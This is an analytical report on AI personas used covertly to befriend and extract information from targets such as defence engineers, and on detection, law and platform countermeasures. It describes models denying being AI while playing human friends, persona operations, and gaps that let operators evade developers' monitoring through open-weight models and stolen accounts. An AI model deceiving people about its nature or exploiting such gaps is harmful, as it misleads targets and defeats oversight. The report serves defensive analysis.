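SCSP forecast that AI could manage "hundreds" of friendly conversations at once. The dating company's personas talked to tens of thousands of people within two weeks, so the number of messages is no longer an obstacle. Ruth would still be harder to reach, because people opened the dating apps hoping to meet someone, and many were ready to pay to keep chatting. The company also didn't need to win over any particular person and lost little when one user left.

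### Assistants that passed messages on

Recorded cases of assistants with a hidden purpose are much rarer, but two Chinese companies came close to running them. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and the companies saved exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days.

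One user, who probably had ties to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance camera records about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek passed on requests from someone working with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry, and these requests included valid logins for a government database. The users had no way of knowing that an American company was receiving what they sent.

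The motive was commercial, and Anthropic has an interest in the story because it competes with both companies. Still, the case shows that whoever runs an assistant can send users' words to another organisation without the users noticing. It also shows how much people in sensitive jobs will type into an assistant. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that an intelligence service arranged this or read the results.

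### Has an AI cultivated a source on its own?

No public case shows an AI agent cultivating a source for a state over several weeks without a person writing or directing the messages. The closest cases each lack something:

| Case | Did it serve a state? | Who handled the conversation | Length of contact | What the operator wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches to people in Syria | Yes, possibly through a contractor | Claude drafted and translated, and a person directed | Several days | Paid reports on Uyghur units |
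| The copied Iranian activist | No, it served an exiled opposition group | Claude, following its operators' instructions | Not stated | Political influence and profiles of contacts |
| The dating apps | No, a company ran them for profit | Claude, with paid workers for video calls | Up to two weeks observed | Payments from users |

An intelligence service could combine these elements without inventing anything. It would need the Syrian operation's targets, the dating company's software, and patience. It is less clear whether a service would want to. Anthropic found that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including whom to target, even when AI did nearly everything else. With only a few valuable targets, an officer has time to read every message. Removing the officer would save little money and add the risk of a mistake that nobody catches.

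Automation makes more sense for keeping in touch with hundreds of people who may never be useful. In a company's records, these friendships would probably look like weeks of dull messages about holidays and work.

### What the companies can't see

Threat reports are weak evidence that no state is using AI agents to befriend targets. When Anthropic's investigators examined the dating apps, they found that the operator's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion or role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Instructions to be Ruth's friend might look just as innocent, so the company would need another clue, such as linked accounts or a report sent to a government, to recognise the espionage.

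Each company also sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic says its view of an influence operation "ends once it's live", and OpenAI couldn't follow the private messages in VAGue Focus. Operators often use several companies' models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language users who refined a phishing system with ChatGPT and wanted to run it on DeepSeek. OpenAI could see the plan but would have needed another source to learn whether it worked.

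In some cases the model runs where no AI company can see it. A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to write software for a national surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on models installed on its owners' computers, so it was unaffected when Anthropic banned the consultant. An intelligence service could likewise use a well-known chatbot to help design an AI friend and then run it on an open-weight model. The chatbot's company would have a record only of some programming work.

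Attribution depends on clues that a careful operator would not leave. OpenAI relied partly on language and working hours to attribute VAGue Focus, and an officer from another country could imitate both. Iranian propaganda officials used foreign phone numbers to hide their locations from Anthropic, but then named their institutions in conversation with Claude. OpenAI points out that people who use AI at every step of a scheme also expose every step. The public cases therefore come disproportionately from people who revealed too much to a chatbot. Some groups also used access stolen from paying customers, so their activity first appeared under an innocent company's name.

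The lack of a public case proves little. If each state operation of this kind had a 10 percent chance of appearing in a threat report (an invented figure), the chance that none of five had appeared would be about 59 percent (0.9⁵). For 20 operations it would be about 12 percent, and for 50 about half of one percent. On these assumptions, a handful could easily have gone unreported, but dozens probably couldn't. An AI company has almost no chance of discovering operations that run on private models, so this calculation is almost no help in estimating how many of those exist.

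The published cases can't show how common each kind of misuse is either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and it decides how much evidence to publish. Both it and OpenAI benefit from looking vigilant, and they also advertise how capable their models are when they describe a dangerous operation. Their findings are more credible when someone else has part of the evidence. In July 2026, for instance, Microsoft described the theft of data through hotel Wi-Fi, before Anthropic reported that the Russian group was doing it. Admissions of failure are also fairly credible, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude helped with one Chinese surveillance operation over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

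OpenAI and Anthropic have no such evidence when the AI conducting the friendship runs on someone else's computers. Outside the service, only Ruth, the people she tells about her friend, and the platform that carries the messages could notice it.

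## How well covert personas can be detected

Ruth reads every message her friend sends and knows more about pumps than anyone at the platform, but she isn't checking whether her friend is an AI. The platform and her employer may be checking, but they see much less of the friendship.

### Recognising an AI in text

In a Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen's version, first released in 2025, eventually involved nearly 500 people. Each judge chatted with both partners side by side, usually for five minutes, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

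| AI partner | Chosen as the human when playing a character | Chosen as the human without a character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | Not tested | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |

Judges who couldn't tell the AI from a person would pick it as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 much more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Ruth's friend would always be playing a character, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for her.

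Unlike Ruth, the judges also knew that one partner was an AI, could ask anything to expose it, and had a real person to compare it with. Nobody had warned Reddit's users about the Zurich team's accounts, which posted for four months without anyone raising a concern. Jones concluded that people who meet strangers online "should be much less confident" that they are talking to a human.

Students at the university did slightly better than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask about life on campus. Keir Giles had the same advantage with Katie Jones. Ruth could ask her friend about people and places in her field. That would be a better test than judging whether the friend sounds human.

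More time might help her, but there is little evidence of this in the tests. The models also passed when the chats lasted 15 minutes. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people mistook AI-written group discussions for human ones in 39 percent of cases, and the length of a discussion made no significant difference. Still, a persona has many more chances to contradict itself over eight months than in 15 minutes.

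People do better in some settings. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put people and AI participants in group chats, where the people could identify the AIs with high confidence. The AIs' messages were more than three times as long on average, and one small model wrote most of the longest ones. People can evidently spot an AI that writes in a recognizably AI style, but that doesn't help much against a persona that a state has carefully prepared.

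### Voices and faces

If Ruth became suspicious, she might ask for a phone call. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged whether short recordings were real. Players recognised 71 percent of the fakes, which came from 138 systems. That was about the same as in a similar study in 2021, but they accepted only 64 percent of the real voices as real, down from 73 percent.

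Ruth could therefore mistakenly trust a synthetic friend, or offend a genuine one whose microphone is poor. Fakes from commercial voice services were the hardest to recognise, with players' accuracy at 61 percent. With practice, overall accuracy rose from 67 percent in a player's first five rounds to 71 percent after fifteen, but the game told players the right answer each time, and Ruth would have no such feedback.

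People's accuracy at detecting AI voices varies widely between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports accuracy between 60 and 80 percent in many earlier experiments. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports only 37.5 percent for the opening lines of scam calls, which is worse than guessing, but the figure is imprecise because the study used 22 participants and 16 clips. Its more useful finding is that people were often fairly confident when they were wrong, because they listened for pauses and filler words that the AI voices also had.

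Detecting a cloned voice is a different problem, because the listener wants to know whether it belongs to a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people mistook clones for the real speaker about 80 percent of the time. Cloning would help an operator impersonate one of Ruth's former colleagues, but not play an invented friend, who has no original voice to match.

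The evidence on video is older. Müller and Choong cite an analysis of 56 studies across several kinds of media, in which people were right 55.5 percent of the time overall and did best with audio. Live calls may be harder to fake than clips, and the dating company in Anthropic's report still paid real people to make the calls. But seeing a real person on a call doesn't prove that the persona is genuine, because the operation may have hired that person.

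### Software that looks for a machine

Software is better than people at recognising AI text. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could tell which chat was with a human in 557 pairs of chats from Jones and Bergen's experiment. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in the wording, was right 89 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 76 percent, compared with 55 percent for the original human judges.

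GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77 percent when it had to judge each chat separately, as a platform would, rather than pick the AI from a pair of chats known to include exactly one. The two language models were right more than 90 percent of the time when the AI played no character, but less than 60 percent when it did. GPTZero's results held up when the AI played a character, but it did poorly with ELIZA, which both language models recognised every time. GPTZero seems to detect patterns typical of modern language models, so a very different kind of system could escape it.

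These figures may also be too high for a case like Ruth's. The judges asked questions designed to expose a machine, and the answers gave the software clues that a friendly chat might not contain. The best detectors were also newer than the AI partners and may have been trained on similar text.

Even with a perfect detector of AI text, Ruth could answer only part of her question. The detector would flag a genuine engineer in Japan who uses AI to translate his messages, and it would miss a human recruiter like Dickson Yeo. It would not help at all against a hidden-purpose assistant, because Ruth already knows that the assistant is software.

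### Software that looks for a purpose

Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, tried to detect what the person making contact wants. They had language models write 1,350 ten-turn conversations. One model played a recruiter, a journalist or someone from a funding agency, and another played the person contacted, who was, for example, very agreeable or not very conscientious. In 900 conversations, the first model had instructions to obtain personal details, financial information or intellectual property. In the other 450, it played the same roles without that aim.

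Ordinary language models and an existing detection system were right between 52 and 68 percent of the time, so some did little better than chance. They relied too much on seeing sensitive information being shared. Failed attacks were fairly easy to spot because the attacker kept repeating blunt requests. Attacks were hardest to spot when the attacker had gained some trust but not yet got what it wanted, a stage that might last for months.

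Kumarage and colleagues' own detector, SE-OmniGuard, was right 81 percent of the time. It splits the work between several models, including one that checks whether the sender is exploiting the target's personality, another that looks for manipulative tactics, and a controlling model that weighs their findings. It also did much better on the trust-building conversations.

The result is promising, but language models wrote both sides of every conversation. The researchers judged the conversations' realism by comparing their outcomes with earlier studies of personality, and had no real attacks for comparison. They also gave SE-OmniGuard the target's personality and a list of possible tactics, which a platform would have to work out for itself. Ten turns might cover only Ruth's first evening with her friend, and Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out long-term information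 gathering.

### Why the pattern matters more than the message

The moderation tools that Gressel and colleagues tested missed every scam because they judged kind messages one at a time. According to *Meta outlines evolving scam and influence threats in latest adversarial report*, a single scam message or account may look legitimate in isolation, but the scam becomes apparent when the same script is sent to many people.

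Ruth's friend might ask in March whether the test rig is working again, in April whether she still has to work weekends, and in May whether her boss liked the results. A considerate friend could ask any of these questions, but together they track the progress of the test programme. An investigator would want to know whether the friend takes as much interest in the rest of Ruth's life.

This takes time to emerge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of an ordinary friend's questions are about Ruth's tests, compared with 10 percent of the agent's. After ten questions, the agent will have asked about the tests once on average, but about 18 percent of ordinary friends will have asked at least once too. After 100 questions, the agent will have asked about them ten times on average, and only about one ordinary friend in 29,000 will have asked at least ten times.

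Real friends vary more than that. Another pump engineer might ask about tests as often as the agent does because he finds them interesting, so counting questions would not distinguish the two. An analyst could check whether the friend returns to a point that Ruth answered vaguely, or asks for details that someone with his claimed job would not need. Her colleagues' conversations may provide the clearest evidence.

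### What platforms and AI developers can see

A platform can compare accounts without interpreting their messages. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a gift-card fraud with more than 500,000 accounts and pages, in which a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of the accounts. The accounts claimed to be in many countries, but Meta traced the core of the network to Nigeria. In another case, Meta removed 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan. They had done almost nothing that could look suspicious, but they had software-generated Hindi names that no native speaker would have used.

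All the influence operations in Meta's report used generative AI in some form. Meta says it identified them through their behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which are hard to hide completely even with AI. Meta found one Iranian network even though it had taken care to limit the technical overlap between its accounts.

The list of people an account contacts may be the best evidence that its friendships are a cover for espionage. Few ordinary engineers would write to 40 strangers in a year who all test pumps for submarines. A specialist recruiter might, so the platform would need to check whether the recruiter's company exists. Reused photographs or life stories would also connect one persona to others.

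Meta has an interest in showing that its methods work, and it can't report the networks it missed. The influence operations also had to attract an audience, whereas a persona that writes privately to a few people leaves far fewer traces. Meta doesn't expect its present advantage to last indefinitely. The signs that users of professional networks rely on may also be weak. *I've gotten thousands of fake LinkedIn profiles removed* (The Profiler), an account by someone who hunts fake profiles, calls LinkedIn's trust signals easy to mimic.

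If the agent runs on an AI developer's service, the developer may see its instructions, list of targets and reports, none of which the platform can see. But the developer is less able than before to tell who is behind the operation. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyber operation, since lone criminals now run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. A well-organised set of friendships with targets therefore wouldn't prove that a state was involved.

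Companies can fill gaps in each other's evidence. OpenAI gave Meta information that led it to a Russian network behind the "International Burke Institute", an invented think tank supposedly based in Israel. Its analysts appeared in AI-generated photographs and videos, and the operators had placed research papers by fictional authors on academic websites. In a separate fraud case, a group that protects older people sent Meta suspicious email addresses, which led it to more than 2,000 accounts. Those accounts used Meta's services mostly for preparation, so Meta would have had little evidence on its own.

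### Contact reports, identity checks and decoys

Ruth's employer can collect the evidence that her colleagues each hold separately. Robin Sage kept gaining connections after people had realised she was fake, because they had nowhere to warn one another. A security department that receives five individually unremarkable reports about five online friends can compare the questions those friends asked and notice that the test rig keeps coming up. It can also pass the reports to a security service, which may have heard from other companies.

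Those reports depend on people noticing something worth reporting, and Ruth may not. Meta notes that many people who see the start of a scam take it for ordinary junk, and that donors to fake charities may never learn they were cheated. An employer will probably get more reports if it asks staff to mention any online contact they have never met who takes an interest in their work, without asking them to decide whether the person is a spy. Punishing staff who have already said too much will make others less likely to report.

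Employers often look for insiders by watching for changes in behaviour. Athow and Hale (2026) explain in *‘A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline’* why this fails with spies who take jobs under false pretences: they have no earlier, honest period for comparison. Ruth's friend has no such period either. He may have been attentive and curious since his first message, so nothing about him has changed.

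An identity check doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the friend. Ruth, or preferably her security department, can call the employer he names, using a number from the employer's own website, and ask whether he works there. They can also look for people who have worked with him. Katie Jones would have failed at once, because the think tank had no record of her. The Burke Institute's papers show why documents are weaker evidence than a colleague who remembers someone. But an identity check can't establish a person's motives, and the Russian-run research center in Latin America had real researchers who would have passed.

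Defenders can also create a decoy profile for an invented person who seems to have the access a spy wants, such as an acoustics engineer at the pump company. Because she has no real friends or colleagues, a much larger share of the people who write to her will be hostile than if she were real. Defenders can reply in her name to keep a hostile correspondent talking, and learn from his questions what his service wants to know.

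The AI victim that Spokoyny and colleagues built worked in much this way against scammers. A similar decoy for spies would need human supervision because it might draw in honest recruiters and lonely strangers. It would also deceive them, and would probably break the platform's rules unless the platform had agreed to it. Decoys detect only the operations that approach them, so Ruth may not be safe even if no spy contacts the decoy.

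### One million conversations

Suppose a platform scans one million conversations, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 99 percent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,900 innocent ones, which is far better than anything in the experiments. It still raises 9,999 false alarms and only 99 true ones.

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

Fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are correct. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 42 working weeks. A detector that correctly classified 81 percent of hostile conversations and 81 percent of innocent ones, roughly Kumarage and colleagues' figure, would raise 81 true alarms and about 190,000 false ones.

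A second signal changes the result greatly if it is independent of the first, meaning that an innocent conversation flagged by the first signal is no more likely than any other innocent conversation to trigger the second. Suppose each further signal appears in 90 percent of hostile cases and 1 percent of innocent ones, and the platform acts only when all the signals are present.

| Signals required | Hostile conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
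|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious pattern of questions | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| The same, plus a device shared with known fake accounts | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| Both, plus contact with many people in the same sensitive job | 80 | 1 | 99% |

But the platform now misses 20 of the 100 hostile conversations instead of one. It would do better to use the third signal to prioritize cases than to ignore every case without it.

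Real signals tend to occur together, even in innocent conversations. An honest recruiter for the marine industry asks people about their work and writes to many engineers, so he is likely to trigger both signals. If 10 percent of the innocent conversations flagged for their questions also showed that pattern of contacts, instead of 1 percent, combining the two signals would give 89 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 8 percent of the alarms would be right.

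The other way to improve the odds is to look where hostile conversations are more common. If 50 of the 100 hostile conversations were among 10,000 involving defence engineers who had agreed to a check, about a third of the original detector's alarms there would be correct. If a decoy received 50 approaches and two were hostile, about 80 percent of the alarms would be correct. These rates are invented too, but they show why a detector that is useless on a whole platform can still be useful to Ruth's security department.

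### The privacy cost

The platform has to examine a million conversations to find those 100, and somebody may then read the private messages of nearly 10,000 innocent people. Some will have written about an illness or an affair. Flagged chats from defence workers would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service that stole them, and a government could use the same scanner to look for its critics.

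Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, so only the people in a conversation can read it. A platform can scan these messages only by doing so on users' own devices or by weakening the encryption. It can usually compare devices, registration details and contact patterns without reading the messages. That is less intrusive, but a list of everyone a journalist writes to can be enough to expose a confidential source.

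Given these numbers, scanning everyone's messages for spies doesn't seem worthwhile. Platforms could start with links between accounts and examine message content only when several signals suggest a covert persona, or when a user asks. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a Messenger feature that lets users send recent chats for an AI scam review. Particle.news reports that messages sent for review temporarily lose their end-to-end encryption and that Meta began testing the feature on chats from new contacts.

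People can also forward suspicious messages to Sago, a chatbot that Mythos Labs runs in Southeast Asia with Meta's support, and Meta receives no user data. Either tool might help Ruth, but only if she already suspected her friend. Even then, if she forwarded only his latest question about the test rig, the message would look like a friend asking about her day at work.

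## Warnings, laws and platform rules

Ruth would be more likely to send in the whole conversation early if someone had already told her how these friendships begin. Security agencies put much of their public effort into such warnings. Governments also have laws against spying, newer laws that require AI to identify itself, and some influence over the companies that provide the accounts and models an operator needs. There is little evidence of how well any of these measures work.

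### Advice to likely targets

*Think Before You Link* (2021), from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), describes a campaign that the British government launched across the civil service in April 2021. CPNI's security and behavioural science experts designed it. A poster in *Think before you link* from NPSA, which replaced CPNI, gives staff four steps: recognise the profile, realise the threat, report it to a security manager and remove the person from the network. An app that helps people spot and report fake profiles followed in May 2022, according to the University of Portsmouth (2022).

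These steps are meant to stop an operation at first contact, before Ruth has made friends with the person messaging her. They would work well against someone like Robin Sage. After eight months of messages, though, Ruth recognises the profile, and she would have to report someone she likes.

Other advice applies earlier, when an intelligence service is still looking for targets. NZSIS tells people not to announce online that they hold a security clearance or work with sensitive information. An agent then has to ask, which takes time and may seem odd. NZSIS also warns about offers that seem too good to be true. This warning is much more useful against offers of $2,000 an hour for interviews than against a friend who offers nothing.

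In 2020 the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center released *The Nevernight Connection*, a short film inspired by Kevin Mallory's case. Such material mostly reaches people who already know they have secrets. Lisenbee warns in *Covert Connections*, an article for a US Air Force journal, that every defence professional is a potential target, however junior. By that reasoning, briefings also need to reach workers who may not think they have secrets, such as dockyard crane drivers.

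The best available figures on awareness come from a University of Portsmouth (2025) survey of 2,000 people who use social media for their careers. Strangers had sent connection requests to 77 percent of them, more than half weren't confident that they could spot a fake profile, and 22 percent didn't understand what counts as confidential information. The university concluded that leaving people to police themselves "isn't working well". But the survey didn't compare people who had seen the campaign with people who hadn't, so the campaign may have helped those it reached.

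It also found that people who prefer to connect with others like themselves accept fewer suspicious profiles. That preference may protect them less against an agent, which can give its persona the same career as Ruth's.

Counts of approaches don't show whether the campaign works. techUK (2021) gives an MI5 estimate that 10,000 government officials were approached over five years, while the 2022 announcement of the app refers to more than 10,000 British nationals in a single year. The groups and periods differ too much to reveal a trend, and a successful campaign would itself produce more reports. NPSA advises employers to check their reporting statistics after a twelve-week campaign, but does not appear to have published combined results.

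The closest good evidence comes from training against phishing emails. In a 2025 study of about 19,500 employees at a Californian hospital system, Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues found that the rate of falling for simulated attacks was less than two percentage points lower among trained staff than among untrained staff. Advice could help Ruth more, because she has months to remember her briefing, while clicking on a link takes a second. But her friend's messages give her much less reason to be suspicious.

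### Espionage law

Criminal law usually applies only after someone has passed on information or agreed to. Britain's National Security Act 2023 replaced old laws under which prosecutors had to show that information could be useful to "an enemy". The new Act refers to a "foreign power" instead, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that a country is an enemy. In September 2025 prosecutors dropped a case under the old law against Christopher Cash and Christopher Berry, whom they had accused of spying for China. They said they lacked the government evidence they needed to show that China had been a threat to national security at the time. Both men denied the charges.

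Under the Act, a person who passes protected information to a foreign power for a harmful purpose can receive a life sentence. Passing on trade secrets or assisting a foreign intelligence service carries up to 14 years in prison. The assistance offence can also cover someone who ought reasonably to have known that their conduct might help such a service. A person who writes increasingly sensitive reports for a consultancy they know little about, and ignores signs that it works for a foreign intelligence service, could therefore be guilty.

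If Ruth worked in Britain and had only complained about a broken test rig to someone she took for a fellow engineer, she would probably not have committed any of these offences. That seems right, and it makes her more likely to come forward, but it also means the law does little to discourage sources from talking in the early months, when an agent would be most useful.

The officer who set up the friendship has clearly broken the law, and the Act covers much of what people do abroad. But he is hard to arrest if he stays at home, because Russia's constitution and China's extradition law both forbid handing over their own citizens. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, was arrested in 2018 after he travelled to Belgium to meet an American aviation engineer he had been cultivating. Belgium extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and he went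 home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. An officer who leaves the conversation to an AI agent has less reason to make such a trip.

An agent can't stand trial, so prosecutors would have to connect its messages to a person. The agent's server is also difficult for police to reach if a hostile government protects it. Police can demand records or seize equipment from companies in their own country, and the FBI could take over the 13 fake consulting websites, but an operator can put up new sites.

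The source and any local helpers are the easiest people to prosecute. Jonathan Toebbe received a little over 19 years in prison for trying to sell submarine secrets. His wife Diana, who kept watch while he left the memory cards, received almost 22. In 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years for hosting laptops that helped overseas North Korean IT workers pass as Americans.

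Espionage law has the most effect on the parts of an operation that an AI agent can't do, such as collecting a package or receiving money. Howard Phillips, a British man sentenced to seven years in prison in 2025, had offered help to two undercover British officers posing as Russians. Stings like this help counter online recruitment because they make would-be sources wonder who is writing to them. Nobody can count the people such cases deter, and recent arrests in Israel suggest that many still take the risk.

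### Rules that make AI identify itself

Disclosure laws are meant to alert people from the first message. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design AI systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. It exempts cases where this is obvious and some uses in fighting crime. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty also covers companies outside the EU if people use their system's output there. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

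A July 2026 amendment postponed other deadlines but not this one, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content has applied to older systems since 2 December.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) also expects an agent to disclose whom it is acting for, which a hidden-purpose assistant conceals. The legal basis for this expectation is weaker. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* notes that the Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the Commission extends it to any agent capable of doing so. About 190 companies have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, but Forkast (2026) reports that the code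 doesn't cover how agents identify themselves.

The rule also has gaps that spies can use. It doesn't cover messages that AI drafts and a person properly reviews and sends, and the Chinese approaches to people in Syria may have been written this way. Platforms that only carry messages have no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to help users detect AI content. The article applies to open-source chatbots, but not to a bare model that someone else must build into a system.

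The EU AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). That wording doesn't limit the exclusion to European intelligence services, so a foreign service could argue that its custom-built persona falls outside the Act. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot couldn't make that argument.

California's older, narrower bot law has since July 2019 forbidden people to use an undisclosed bot to deceive someone into buying something or to influence a vote (Akin Gump, *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019). Ruth's friend does neither. Lawmakers were mainly worried about commercial and political deception at the time, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). AB 410 would have amended the law, but a committee held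 the bill in August 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 410*, 2025).

Two newer Californian laws come closer to covering covert AI agents. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* describes one for "companion chatbots", which can sustain a relationship and meet a user's emotional needs. Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports another that will require large businesses to disclose their AI chatbots.

| Rule | Applies from | Would it cover Ruth's friend? |
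|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | It binds the company that provides the AI system, but not the platform that carries the messages |
| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | No, because he isn't selling anything or seeking votes |
| California's companion chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | Possibly, if someone offers the system in California and a user could take it for human |
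| California's rule for large businesses | 2027 | No, unless a large business runs him |

A hostile service will ignore all of these rules, but they can still make its work harder because it may want to use products from companies that obey them. Gressel and colleagues found that leading models denied being AI when they played a human friend, and developers now have a legal reason to prevent that in Europe. If they do, the operator would need to get around the safeguard or use a different model. A company selling ready-made fake companions, like the dating apps that Anthropic exposed, would also risk a large fine if it had European customers, so spies could have fewer such products to buy.

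Disclosure also carries a risk, because if legitimate systems always identify themselves, people may assume that anyone who doesn't is human. The think tank interface argues that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient for trust in AI. Article 50 has applied for only four months, so it is too early to know whether the benefit of disclosure outweighs this risk.

### Checking identities on professional networks

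Platforms can try to stop a persona before it contacts anyone. LinkedIn stopped 11.6 million fake accounts at registration in the first half of 2021, according to Professional Security. That figure doesn't include the fake accounts that got through.

LinkedIn lets members confirm their identity with an official document, or their job with a work email address. In 2025 it began asking people who add a recruiter's or executive's title to verify their workplace. Such a check would have stopped the fake Katie Jones profile, but it would not have stopped Dickson Yeo, who used his own name. Criminals and intelligence services can also steal or rent verified accounts.

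An optional verification badge is of limited use while few people have one. LinkedIn said in 2025 that more than 80 million of its over one billion members, or less than 8 percent, had verified something about themselves. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 genuine strangers and ten fake ones write to marine engineers, and none of the fakes is verified. If 8 percent of the genuine strangers have a badge, about 1 percent of the unverified strangers are fake, hardly more than if nobody had a badge. If 95 percent have one, the share rises to 17 percent, and the engineers have a good reason to be careful with unverified strangers.

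Getting to 95 percent would require heavy pressure on everyone else. People who use a pseudonym to escape an abusive partner or a repressive government would have to trust a company with their identity documents. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor may have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A verified network also helps the spy by confirming that Ruth works at the pump company.

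### Personhood credentials

In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described personhood credentials, which would let people prove that they are human without saying who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person and give them only one credential. When that person signed up for a website, their device would use cryptography to prove that they held a valid credential, without revealing which one. The device would give each website a different pseudonym, so that the websites and the issuer couldn't combine their records to track the person.

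The network could still limit each credential to one account. An operator who wanted 300 personas would then need credentials from 300 people. The limit would hinder an operation's growth and make banned accounts harder to replace.

A personhood credential would do much less to stop an officer from befriending a single valuable target. The officer could use his own credential and then let an agent write every message, since the credential proves only that a person stands behind the account. He could also pay strangers for their credentials. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the risk of theft and transfer, and discuss limits such as asking people to renew their credentials.

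A harder problem is that a hostile government could issue credentials itself and give its intelligence service as many technically valid ones as it liked. Networks could refuse credentials from that country, but they would shut out millions of real people, including dissidents who may most need to reach the outside world.

Even an honest issuer could exclude people. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others lack a suitable phone. Biometric systems could reach some of them but also face objections. In 2023 Kenya suspended enrolment in World, a project that scans people's irises, and in 2024 Spain ordered it to stop collecting such data.

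The anonymity also depends on how the system is designed and who runs it. If people need a credential to speak online, a government that can withdraw it has a new way to silence critics, even if it can't read what they write. So credentials seem better suited to optional uses, such as a group for defence engineers, than to the whole internet. No published trial has shown whether they reduce covert recruitment.

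### Customer checks by AI developers

AI developers can refuse a customer at the start, which interrupts an operation while it is being set up, or close the account later, which can cut off an agent that has already befriended a target. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify a person's official identity before using some of its most advanced models. The same year, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by entities in places such as China, wherever those companies are based.

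The threat reports show that developers close accounts, but rarely show what the operators did next. The consultant working with Mali's intelligence service had already finished a system that didn't need Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek reached it through those companies' services. Operators can also use stolen accounts, whose real owners have already passed the developer's checks.

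Stricter checks would also burden honest customers, such as a researcher in a poor country whose documents the checking company doesn't recognise. These checks are easiest to justify for accounts that could do unusual harm, for example by controlling hundreds of profiles on a messaging service.

Banning an account is more useful when companies share information, because the operator often has accounts on other platforms. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where leading AI developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence about threats. A developer that found a list of pump engineers in an operator's instructions could warn the engineers' employers through the centre. The centre would need rules on whose conversations companies may pass to a government, or customers would have good reason to fear that it is a form of surveillance.

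None of these measures applies to an open-weight model running on a state's own computers. Cloud companies can check their customers, but a government can buy its own computers. Developers could try to remove dangerous abilities before releasing a model, as they might with knowledge of how to make weapons, but the ability that matters here is friendly conversation, which is much of what ordinary users want.

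Customer checks therefore protect best against operators who need the strongest models or don't have their own hardware. An intelligence service may not need the strongest model to befriend Ruth, since even the old Google model in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment did well.

### Bans on foreign chatbots and models

Governments can keep a suspect assistant away from sensitive work. Australia banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, and Taiwan told government agencies not to use them. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February. It then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to another Chinese company without their consent, and allowed downloads again in April.

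The South Korean finding is useful evidence because it concerns actual data transfers, but it doesn't show that Chinese intelligence received any of the data. A workplace ban would still prevent officials from pasting secret reports into the app at work, and a government doesn't need proof of spying to impose one.

Even with a device ban, Ruth could still use the same assistant on her own phone, especially if her employer gives her nothing as good for tidying up reports. Approving an assistant with sensible limits may work better for the employer than forbidding more of them.

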